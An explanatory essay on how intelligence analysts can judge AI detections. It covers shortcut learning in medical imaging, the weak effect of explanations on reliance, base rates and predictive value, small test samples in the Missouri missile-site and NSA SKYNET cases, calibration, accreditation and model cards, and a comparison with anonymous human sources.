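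The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

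They then tested whether the pneumonia networks exploited such clues. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same two places and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those two places and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the uneven split clearly improved the network's performance where it was trained and worsened it elsewhere.

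A more extreme case comes from the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of network that many groups were then announcing. They used 408 positive images, many cropped from scientific articles, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. As with the model Vandenburgh described, the positive and negative images came from different collections, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

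To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. After further tests, the team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

In both studies, the researchers first saw the problem in an ordinary test on images from elsewhere. Better tests may not replace explanations, though, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network trained to find collapsed lungs may learn to find tubes. It would test well in any hospital that treats collapsed lungs, but would miss a patient who has just arrived and has no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that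 testing on outside data may not reveal a shortcut.

A model of ship emissions could go wrong in the same way. Suppose most of the confirmed smugglers in its training data were ships that a navy was already following, and their recordings include their radio replies to the patrol boat. The model could learn to recognise the replies. It would then have an excellent record on every route, because navies hail suspicious ships everywhere, but it would find only smugglers that a navy had already found. An attribution that marked the radio replies would quickly reveal this problem.

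Later work has confirmed that shortcut learning is common and has offered ways to look for it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that it is not limited to Covid-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data doesn't necessarily help. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the design had made little difference, while better data had helped considerably. So there is no reason to assume that newer models avoid the problem.

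*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for shortcuts in the data instead of the model. Researchers train small "detective" networks to respond to a single irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can then separate the positive images in a collection from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method doesn't require explaining any model, but it can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

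### The tanks and the weather

People in the field usually illustrate shortcuts with an unverified story about tanks. In a common version, researchers trained a neural network for the US Army to find camouflaged tanks among trees. It correctly sorted all the photographs they had not used in training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather.

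*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story. In some, the sunny photos are the ones with tanks. In others, the network responds to the time of day or to how the film was developed, and in one it has to tell real tanks from plywood ones. The essay concludes that this probably never happened. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin pointed out that one picture had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one.

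The essay also corrects a similar story, about a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Marco Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. After seeing explanations of its outputs, almost all of the participants identified the snow, and their trust in the network dropped substantially. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is as easy to recognise as snow.

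### What people do with explanations

An analyst has a harder task than Ribeiro's participants because most of the flags she sees may be right, and she needs to spot the few that are wrong. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, and several experiments have tested whether explanations help people do this.

In a well-known 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and his co-authors, participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made participants more accurate, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

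*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests when to expect such a result. It reanalyses two earlier experiments to estimate how much each explanation could have added to what a person already knew. In one, on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the other, on judging the sentiment of texts, they added almost nothing, presumably because readers can already see that a word like "awful" signals a negative review.

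In the experiments in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people also followed an AI's predictions slightly more often when they saw them with a neutral explanation than when they saw the predictions alone. The effect tapered off when the explanations became extremely persuasive.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more informative because it counts right and wrong advice separately. Its AI combined several types of data, and participants received either one overall recommendation or a separate one for each type. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the overall recommendation and by 3.8 points with the separate ones. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

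If a model is usually right, getting people to agree with it more often will improve their average, and that seems to be where those few points came from. But more agreement doesn't protect an agency against the model's confident mistakes, which are the ones it most wants its analysts to catch.

Giving people a way to check the advice may work better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) attached links to a chatbot's claims about a dataset so that readers could see the steps and results behind each one. In one crowdsourced experiment, readers with links tended to rate correct claims as more accurate than readers with no explanation did. In another, they rated false claims as less accurate than readers with no explanation or only the computer code did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is consistent with this.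 Its participants tended to rely on the AI more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they made more use of the underlying evidence. But the correlations were weak, and people who already trusted the AI may simply have preferred its explanations.

This is discouraging in the ship example, because a link to the ship's data leads only to figures that the analyst can't read. The explanations that seem to help most are available mainly for detections she can check, and those are the detections for which she least needs an explanation.

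Similar past cases may be more useful to her. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises work by Chen and co-authors, who gave non-experts an AI's advice along with either highlighted features or examples of similar cases. In both of their tasks, only the examples improved overall performance. For the ship, the software could display the ten most similar voyages and what inspectors found on each, which would be both an explanation and a very small track record. However, the software would probably judge similarity by the model's own measure, so if the model has learned to recognise replies to patrol boats, all ten voyages will be ones where the ship was replying to a patrol boat.

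### Too much trust and too little

An analyst can also make mistakes when she has no explanation to mislead her. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when she acts on a wrong flag, and errors of omission, when she does nothing because no flag appeared, as with the ten launchers the model missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's output despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

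Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024) examined both distrust of algorithms and excessive trust in them among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Participants' responses also depended on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly or lightly tested, so a bare mention of a record can affect what people do.

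Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They found that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They suspect military training helps but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from 529 invited, and none was doing the actual job. The experiment compared sources of advice and did not test explanations.

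Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This complicates relying on a record, because people are likely to look less carefully for exceptions as the record improves.

Evidence about intelligence analysts themselves is scarce. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a July report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how AI systems should express uncertainty. Dreslin and Baweja had not yet conducted the study, so the report has no findings of its own about analysts' behaviour. It does review earlier work, including a 2025 study in which Mandeep Dhami and co-authors compared words and pictures as ways to convey uncertainty in intelligence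 analysis. Analysts in that study were inconsistent with every format.

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, gives some reasons for this gap in the evidence. Few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, so samples may be too small for statistically significant results. Researchers also rarely learn what would have happened if an analyst had decided otherwise. For now, an agency that expects explanations to make its analysts more discerning is relying mostly on experiments with people who aren't analysts, and those experiments offer little support for that expectation.

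### Plausible, and false to the model

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Engineers call an attribution faithful if the features it marks affected the output. Most methods produce their explanations after the model has given its output, and Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes many of these explanations as plausible rationalisations that fit what people expect a cause to look like. Tran adds that different methods can give contradictory attributions for the same output.

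People are poor at noticing this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that readers of long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking whether they are accurate or even coherent. The retired captain's account of short-range radar is the sort of explanation an analyst would believe. It is true of radars, but it would sound equally convincing if the model had flagged the ship for its radio traffic.

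DeGrave and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their saliency maps. The maps had highlighted the letters and tokens that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers swapped these markers between an X-ray of a patient with Covid-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it, then ran the network again. The network's predicted odds of infection rose about a million-fold for the patient without Covid-19 and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient.

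Any edit to an image might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only about four of these swaps raised the first patient's odds more than swapping the marker did, and none lowered the second patient's odds more. The maps had therefore correctly shown that the markers mattered to the network.

An agency could do the same for the ship by replacing the eleven marked minutes with an ordinary stretch from one of the ship's earlier voyages and checking whether the score falls. For comparison, it would then replace other eleven-minute stretches chosen at random. If the score falls sharply only when the marked minutes are replaced, the attribution is faithful.

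A fall in the score is good evidence for an attribution, but if the score doesn't fall, the marked feature may still have played a part, because a model may have several clues that are each enough on their own. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough for their network to name the source with at least 95% certainty. Erasing the metal token from such an image would probably have changed the score very little, even though the token was a strong clue.

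### What testing can do instead

These swaps are themselves tests, so testing a model and explaining it overlap. Testers can also check whether a suspected shortcut matters by balancing the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, or by trying the model on a new route.

Breaking down the errors in a record can also reveal signs of trouble. Cofone and Strandburg propose that when an algorithm's errors are unevenly distributed, whoever runs it should have to justify the pattern and perhaps disclose more. An agency could apply this to its vendors. If most of the ship model's false alarms involve a single make of radar, the vendor should have to explain why before the agency relies on the model again.

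The boardings are enough to show that the flags indicate transfers. The analyst needs the captain's theory to judge when the flags might stop indicating them, for instance if a manufacturer starts selling radars that change their range setting automatically.

Testing cannot easily show engineers what to test for. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Zech and colleagues noticed the visible differences only when they went through the images by hand. Similarly, someone has to think of patrol boats before anyone can test for them. An attribution can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, which can be useful even if the attribution is often wrong, because engineers can test its suggestions.

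A test also can't include what the analyst knows about this particular night. The record gives her flag a 75% chance of being right. If the attribution is faithful and points to eleven minutes of short-range radar, she can check what else was happening then. She may find that a fishing fleet lay across the ship's course at 2:10, in which case 75% is too high. If the sea was empty, she can ask whether any satellite passed over that stretch of water during those eleven minutes, a much easier request to fill than a search of the whole voyage.

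## Measuring accuracy when targets are rare and the truth is seldom known

The analyst's 75% figure came from navies that boarded 60 ships and looked inside. Few agencies have such a record. They are more likely to have a test report that gives a model's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and someone has to use those figures to work out how often a flag will be right.

### From error rates to predictive value

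Suppose the agency buys a better launcher model, which flags 95% of launchers instead of 90% and has the same false alarm rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines this ratio with the base rate:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

With 100 launchers in a million scenes, the odds that a given scene contains one are 1 to 9,999. A flag raises them to 95 to 9,999, which is a probability of 0.94%. Counting gives the same answer, since the model flags 95 launchers and 9,999 empty scenes. In terms of probabilities, the rule is

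predictive value = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate.

The better model raises the predictive value only from 0.89% to 0.94%, and even a model that found every launcher would stay below 1%. Nearly all the flags come from the 999,900 empty scenes, so the agency gains far more by reducing false alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the model would flag only 100 empty scenes along with its 95 launchers, and 49% of its flags would be right.

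The 49% figure assumes that there are 100 launchers, but the agency doesn't know how many there are and may be searching partly to find out. With 10 launchers in the million scenes, the same model's flags would be right about 9% of the time, and with 1,000 they would be right about 90% of the time. A vendor therefore cannot promise a predictive value, however well it has tested its product.

The agency can raise the base rate by choosing where to search. If one scene in 20 near garrisons contains a launcher, 83% of the flags there will be correct, even from the model with the 1% false alarm rate. But the general may be worried about a launcher that has left its garrison for the forest.

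For launchers, analysts can also estimate the predictive value without the formula, by opening 100 flagged scenes and counting how many show a launcher. But for ships, unless somebody boards a good number of them, the agency has to calculate it from error rates and a guess at how many ships are smuggling.

### How much testing a claim needs

Testers have to establish the error rates first. Suppose they show the model 59 scenes that contain launchers, and it flags all 59. If its true sensitivity were 95%, the chance of this result would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and a lower sensitivity would make the chance smaller. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of being misled by a lucky result, so they can claim with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is above 95%. With 58 scenes they could not, because the chance would be 5.1%. If the model misses one launcher, they need 93 scenes to make the same claim.

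The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If a model flags none of n empty scenes, the result supports a claim that its false alarm rate is below about 3 divided by n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 empty scenes with no flags. The table lists the number of scenes needed for other rates and the results each rate would produce in the launcher search at 95% sensitivity.

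| False alarm rate | False flags in a million scenes | Share of flags that are right | Empty scenes needed to claim a lower rate, with none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 300,000 |

Empty scenes are hard to collect because somebody has to know that they are empty. At two minutes a scene, an analyst would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 of them, and even if she saw no launcher, she might have missed one.

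Known launchers are scarcer. An agency may learn where one stood from a defector, an arms inspector or a war, and by then the army may have switched to a new type. If the agency has photographed the new type five times and the model found it every time, testers can claim with 95% confidence only that the model's sensitivity is above 55%.

This arithmetic also assumes that the scenes are independent. Fifty-nine photographs of the same six trucks, taken on one sunny afternoon, give testers little more information than six photographs would. And since the record that matters is for similar cases, testers would need 59 launchers in snow, another 59 under trees, and so on.

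### Sixteen missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a search much like the launcher example, by a University of Missouri team that had a fairly complete list of the right answers. The search covered about 88,600 square kilometres of China's south-eastern coast, an area about the size of mainland Portugal. The targets were easier to find than trucks, because a missile site usually has four to six launch pads in a ring and stays where it is.

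The researchers trained a neural network on images of 94 sites elsewhere in China and 376 places without a site, plus copies of these images that they had flipped, rotated and shifted. The network then scored 19.7 million overlapping squares of the coast, each 256 metres wide. It flagged 9,278 squares, and other software merged neighbouring flagged squares into 2,079 candidate sites.

The area contained 16 known sites, of which 15 were among the candidates. Only 0.7% of the candidates were real, but the network made the search much faster. Three students with some experience of satellite imagery took 60 hours on average to search the coast by eye. Four novices took 42 minutes on average to go through the candidates, and were about as accurate. A predictive value this low is good enough to prompt an analyst to look when she can reject a wrong candidate in a second or two.

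The human reviewers also made errors. One novice rejected four of the 15 real sites the software showed. The two most experienced reviewers accepted all 15 and no false detections.

The sixteenth site never reached the reviewers. The network had flagged it with a score of 99.999%, but the merging software discarded the flag because it had no neighbours. A test of the network alone would have counted this site as a success, so an agency needs to test every step between the image and the analyst's screen.

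*Wanted AI that can spy*, a magazine article in IEEE Spectrum, describes the same search as "98 percent accurate" and gives its time as 42 minutes. That was the novices' time, and the computers needed about 13 hours. The 98% seems to come from an earlier test on the training images, in which the team repeatedly held back a fifth of them. It is the average of the share of missile sites that the network recognised and the share of empty places that it did not flag. One in five images in that test showed a missile site, but such sites are far rarer along the coast of China.

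That test was also too small to predict the number of false alarms. The network wrongly flagged about one of the 376 empty places, which is compatible with any false alarm rate up to about 1.3%. At that upper rate, a search of 19.7 million squares would have produced some 250,000 false flags. The team sensibly raised the threshold from 50% to 99% before the search, but they had to run it to learn how many flags they would get.

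Sixteen sites are also too few to settle the network's sensitivity. It found 15 of them, or 94%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. Some of the same researchers later tried to improve the ranking of candidates by combining separate detections of the objects that make up a site (Cannaday and colleagues, 2020, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*). This also helps an analyst, who can see which objects the software has marked.

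### Seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had far fewer known cases when it tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers from phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains slides about the project, dated June 2012, that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The software scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan on 80 features of how their owners travelled and made calls. It used metadata, which records where a phone was and whom it contacted, but not what people said.

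The developers had seven phones that belonged to known couriers. They trained a model on six, tested whether it could pick out the seventh among other Pakistani phones, and repeated this with each phone left out in turn. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed none belonged to a courier. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, the best model trained on these phones had a false alarm rate of 0.18%.

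The test included many ordinary phones but only seven couriers. Finding half of them must mean finding three or four, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Treating the random phones as innocent was reasonable at this stage. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, only about two of the 100,000 phones would have been theirs, too few to make much difference to the count of 180 false alarms.

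To get more examples, the developers collected phone numbers from agency reports containing the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000. If two of those eight belonged to undiscovered couriers, a quarter of the apparent false alarms would be correct detections. The method was also partly circular, because the developers chose some of the example phones for moving the way they expected a courier's phone to move.

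In another test described in the slides, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had chosen to collect their communications. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The developers took this as a hopeful sign. The software's choices did overlap with the analysts', but tasked phones belong to people the agency found interesting, who may not be couriers. The slides also don't establish whether the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

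The best-known critique is *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016). It calculates that a false alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million people would mislabel 99,000 of them. At 0.008% the figure is 4,400, not the 15,000 the article gives, because the article applied that rate to the whole population of Pakistan instead of the phones the NSA had scanned. If there were 1,000 couriers and the software found half of them, about 0.5% of its flags would be right at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one.

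George Danezis, a computer scientist whom they quote, pointed out that the result would be much better in a group already likely to contain targets, such as people within two calls of a known suspect. The likelihood ratio at the higher false alarm rate is about 280, so if one phone in 100 in such a group belonged to a courier, a flag would be right about 74% of the time.

Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights, made the harshest comments. He objected that there were too few known terrorists, and that if the NSA had tested the model on the records it trained on, its assessment was worthless. The first objection is right. The second holds only if the NSA tested the model that way, a condition that some retellings dropped. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), for example, repeats the worry that the software was not tested on new data,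 although the slides describe holding out each courier in turn. Ball was milder in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, where he called the algorithm good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

Grothoff and Porup add that the seven came from a known cluster, while the ordinary phones came from all over the country. If members of one network behave alike, this makes the test easier than the real task. A model that had learned one group's habits would do well at finding that group's seventh member but might miss couriers who worked for other groups.

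The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who travelled to interview militants. If "courier" means somebody who moves like one, the software classified him correctly. But the slide also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which nothing in the test could have justified.

There is much less evidence for the title's claim about killing. The slides describe their results as preliminary and don't show that anyone used these scores to choose a target for a drone strike. Grothoff and Porup themselves ask whether analysts reviewed each person first. The figures would be a serious problem even if the system were used only to choose whose phones to monitor.

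### Who supplied the right answers

A large test can still mislead if the labels used to score it are wrong. In imagery, those labels usually come from a person looking at the same images used in the test. Marcum and colleagues call part of their own labelling "necessarily subjective" because crews move missiles between sites and a single image often can't show whether a site is in use. They accepted a site if it had several launch areas and other typical features in a recognisable pattern.

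A model's score on such a test measures how often it agrees with the people who labelled the scenes. Suppose testers draw 30,000 random scenes from the launcher search. About three will contain a launcher. If the labellers miss all three and the model flags them, its correct detections are counted as false alarms and it fails the test. If the model misses them too, it passes. Testers usually try to prevent such errors by having several people label each scene, which catches carelessness but not a launcher that nobody can see in the picture.

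Of the 16 sites counted in Missouri, 14 came from a public list, and people searching by eye found the other two. Marcum and colleagues were "extremely confident" in the total because several searchers, working separately, found no more. But the searchers were all looking for the same visible patterns, so their agreement is weak evidence that they missed no well-camouflaged sites. The team also left 361 valid sites out of its worldwide collection because they were too wide for the network's window, so the test results don't cover large sites.

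Ships raise a different problem, which medical researchers call verification bias. A hospital that performs biopsies only on patients with a positive scan learns about the scan's false alarms but not the cancers it missed. Likewise, the navies' 45 smugglers out of 60 boardings don't show how many smugglers the model missed.

Suppose the model flagged only those 60 ships and passed 2,000 others. To look for misses, the navies could board 150 of those 2,000 at random. If they found no smugglers, then by the rule of three, up to 2% of the 2,000, or 40 ships, could still be smuggling. The model's sensitivity could then be as low as 53%. To learn much more, the navies would have to board many more ships, and a navy is unlikely to use its patrols on ships that nobody suspects.

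The 75% may be too high. If the model had flagged 200 real ships, the navies would probably have chosen to board those with a bad reputation or those an informant had reported. If only 20% of the remaining 140 were smugglers, the model's predictive value would be about 37%. An agency can avoid this error by choosing some of the ships it boards at random, or at least by recording why it chose each one.

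Testers who lack real targets often use substitutes, such as their own army's trucks or artificial images. These are useful for finding faults, since a model that misses an undisguised truck in a field will not do better in a forest. Success is harder to interpret, because artificial images may share some trace of the software that made them, and the model may learn to recognize that trace instead of the target, much as the hospital networks learned the metal tokens.

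Finally, a model's accuracy record goes out of date. Even without using decoys, the army paints its launchers, parks them somewhere else, or changes the trucks. Agencies also often learn the truth late. An agency may need a year to find out what a ship was carrying, and if engineers retrain the model every few weeks, the answer will only show how an old version performed.

### Confident and wrong

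An analyst sees a score as well as a flag, but she can't read the score as a probability unless it is calibrated. Testers can sometimes correct an uncalibrated score. If only 140 of 200 past detections that scored about 0.9 were right, testers can relabel that score as 0.7, and the analyst can then read it as a probability.

The correction holds only while conditions such as the base rate stay the same. If half of the test scenes contained launchers, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the evidence multiplied the odds by nine. In the million-scene search, evidence of the same strength raises the odds only to 9 to 9,999, a probability below 0.1%. Someone who knows both base rates can adjust the score with Bayes' rule.

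No such formula helps when the targets look different from those in the training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reported an example that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described in 2021. An experimental program had learned from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the people who had chosen the training data.

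Some accounts have overstated the episode. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test. The 90% was the program's own confidence score, and he didn't say that its operators had believed it. He also didn't say how many missiles the test included, or whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of detections that were right. The case shows that a confidence score can be badly wrong after the sensor and angle change, but Simpson's account is too vague to show how often this happens.

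Commercial models still had trouble with government sensors in 2026, which suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. Ideally, developers would train on every sensor, angle and season, but Defense One noted that Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from all sides than pedestrians are.

Agencies may also have reasons to train models on single regions. Marcum and colleagues found that their network for China scored 98.2% on Chinese sites, while one trained on more than 20 times as many sites from around the world scored 96.4% on a worldwide test. They suggested that agencies might benefit from building separate models for separate regions. The comparison is rough because the two networks were tested on different images and the Chinese test had only 94 sites. If the suggestion is right, an agency would gain accuracy in the regions its models covered but would have to be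 more careful everywhere else.

An error as large as the Air Force's takes little work to notice when analysts can check the detections. If they had opened ten detections with scores around 0.9, they would have expected nine to be right. At a true rate of 25%, they would have found two or three. A calibrated model would produce a result that poor in fewer than one in 7,000 such checks. So a team that starts using a launcher model in a new region can learn on the first morning whether the scores are far off.

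Nobody can do this with ten ships. An agency can watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of flags. If the model usually flags five ships a week and then flags 80, something has probably changed; perhaps a manufacturer has updated its radars. This monitoring needs no ground truth, but it can miss a serious change. If smugglers buy the new radar and start to look like ordinary ships, the number of flags may fall by only one or two a week, and the analyst may take that for good news.

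### What a certificate covers

In August 2024, NGA announced a pilot program for accrediting models, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes the aim as a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable such models are. Whitworth, quoted in Via Satellite (2024), defines accreditation more narrowly, as mainly an inspection of how a model was built and tested.

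Whitworth also saw it as a matter of conduct. He wanted anyone who touches the agency's code to understand "that we're staying principled", according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024). The agency has good reason to care about this because its work supports military targeting.

Inspecting procedures could help a lot, because many of the faults above are procedural. An inspector can ask whether the testers kept their test images out of training, where the empty scenes came from, who labelled them, and whether anyone looked for misses. An inspector could have told the NSA's developers that seven couriers were too few, and the Missouri team that its merging software also needed a test.

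A programme can follow every procedure, honestly report a false alarm rate of 0.01%, and still be wrong in half of its launcher flags. The certificate can't include the predictive value, because that depends on how many launchers there are where the agency is searching. An analyst also can't learn from testing done before a model enters service that this morning's images come from a different angle, or that engineers have retrained the model since.

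Developers can use a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, training data and test results, to supply some of the missing information. For the launcher model, a useful card would give the sensitivity and false alarm rate at the threshold in use, for each sensor and type of terrain. It would also give the number of real launchers and empty scenes behind each figure, since a sensitivity of 100% could mean five launchers detected out of five. Finally, it would state how the testers knew what was in each scene, when they ran the test, and which version of the model they used.

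An analyst with such a card and a rough idea of the number of launchers could estimate how likely a flagged object is to be a launcher. For the ship model, she should first look for the number of ships that were boarded even though the model hadn't flagged them. That number will usually be zero, in which case she can't use the card to estimate how many smugglers the model misses.

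## Human sources whose identity analysts are not told

Analysts rarely have anything like a model card for human sources, but they use the sources' reports anyway. Suppose a clerk in a foreign port secretly works for the agency and reports that the ship moved crates to a fishing boat on Tuesday night. The analyst doesn't know his name or where he works. She gets only a line describing him as a source with direct access whose earlier reports have mostly proved accurate, and she may use his report in an assessment on that basis.

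People who want to use unexplained detections can argue from this practice. The analyst can't question the clerk or the model. In both cases she has a short description of past accuracy and depends on a colleague who knows more. If she may rely on the clerk, it seems arbitrary to forbid her to rely on the model. An agency should find this argument more persuasive than the one about lithium, because it concerns something the agency already does every day.

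### What stands behind the clerk's report

The clerk's case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and meets agents, knows his job, his debts and whom he resents, and can ask how he came to see the crates. Before the report goes out, colleagues remove whatever might identify the clerk. His name stays in a compartment, a body of information that only people on a list may read, because a leak could get him killed.

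The officer also has to validate him, which means establishing that he is who he claims to be, that he could have known what he reports, and that he isn't inventing it or working for the other side. Officers ask an agent questions they already know the answers to, press him for documents, and compare his reports with what they learn later. US directives on sourcing require analysts to pass some of this on to readers, so the line about the clerk should reflect a lot of work.

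Many services also rate each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Admiralty Scale*, a reference file for software developers, lists NATO's labels. The letters run from A, "completely reliable", to E, "unreliable", with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1, "confirmed by other sources", to 5, "improbable", with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. Under the definitions that Dragos reproduces, the rater must consider the letter and the number independently, so an improbable report from a usually reliable source is rated B5.

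People have trouble keeping the letter and number ratings separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that raters tended not to combine a high letter with a low number, or the reverse. Work by Miron, Patten and Halpin in 1978 suggests that raters use the letter as a cue to the number, but not the number as a cue to the letter. Mixed ratings also confuse readers. In two small experiments that David Mandel and his co-authors described in 2023, professional analysts judged how likely information was to be accurate, given its letter and number. The further apart the two ratings were, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst was when judging the same pair again.

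The scale fits a model badly because the share of a model's flags that are right depends on how common launchers are in the scenes it searches. If the launcher model has a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about 49% of its flags are right in the million-scene search, which sounds like a D, "not usually reliable". Near the garrisons, where one scene in 20 contains a launcher, about 99.8% of its flags would be right, which sounds like an A.

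The number is no easier to choose. A 5 is for information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with a target's established behaviour. Taken literally, that definition would give a 5 to every detection from a model that flags ships for departing from their usual pattern. A 6 would be fairer, but it would leave the reader with only the letter, and the research suggests that he will assume the information is about as good as the source.

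### What entitles a hearer to believe

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust witnesses only because we have found that what people say usually matches the facts. On his view, the clerk and the model each deserve as much belief as their track records support.

C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has checked other people's statements against the facts, and that anyone who tried would find that she knows most of the facts from other people. He also argued that a child could not learn a language from speakers whose statements had no connection with the truth. He concluded that other people's word is a basic source of knowledge, like memory, and that a hearer may accept it unless she has a reason not to.

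This argument gives only a little support for believing the clerk, because officers have many reasons to doubt agents, who may want money, revenge or a visa. It gives no support for believing the model, because nobody learned a language from launcher detectors, and everyone could understand what a detector's flags meant even if it were wrong about every scene. Its users have only the kind of reason Hume described for believing it, which is experience of its past accuracy.

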